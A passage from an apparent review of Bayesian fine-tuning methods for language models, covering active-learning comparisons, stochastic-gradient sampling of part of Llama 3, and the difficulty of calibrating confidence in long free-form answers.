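In the other test, each model started with ten labelled examples and repeatedly chose ten more to learn from. All the Bayesian methods except Laplace-LoRA reached a lower NLL than the single adapters, and ScalaBL did especially well. The Bayesian methods chose examples by disagreement and the single adapters by entropy, so the lower NLL reflects both better choices of data and better predictions from that data. Laplace-LoRA may have done badly because so few examples give a poor estimate of the curvature.

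Samplawski and colleagues conclude that someone who mainly wants a calibrated classifier should probably collect validation data and use temperature scaling. Most of the Bayesian methods averaged ten samples, each requiring a full pass through the model. Laplace-LoRA avoided the repeated passes, but its memory use during prediction grew steeply with model size.

### Sampling part of Llama 3

Stochastic-gradient sampling can also work on part of a language model. *Scalable Bayesian Learning with posteriors* (2024) introduces software for this and applies it to Llama 3. The experiment used stochastic gradient Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on 218 million of the model's 8 billion weights, many more than a typical adapter has. Sommer and Rügamer cite it to argue for sampling.

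The sampled models detected out-of-distribution inputs with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.80 for one model trained by ordinary gradient descent. But their loss on English text was higher, at 4.40 compared with 4.20, so they gave the correct tokens about 18% less probability on average (geometric mean). The higher AUROC does not show that the sampled models' probabilities were calibrated.

### From multiple choice to long answers

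Most of these tests use questions with a fixed list of answers, exactly one of which counts as correct. One can then read the probability of an option as the probability that it is right, and check its calibration directly. When a model writes a free answer, the product of its token probabilities is only the probability of that exact wording. "Canberra" and "The capital is Canberra" are both correct answers to the same question, but the model divides probability between them. Length also lowers the probability of an answer, so a correct answer of 20 tokens with a probability of 0.95 each has a total probability of only 0.36.

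Averaging the token probabilities instead of multiplying them removes most of the effect of length, but the result still measures how predictable the wording is, so a false sentence made of predictable words can score highly. Averaging over adapters does not change this, because the sampled models also predict tokens. Calibrating confidence in long answers requires a score for each whole answer and a label for whether it is true. In the mathematics results, for example, Bayesian-LoRA had an ECE of 5.8% within the 14B model's solutions, but about half of the final answers were wrong.
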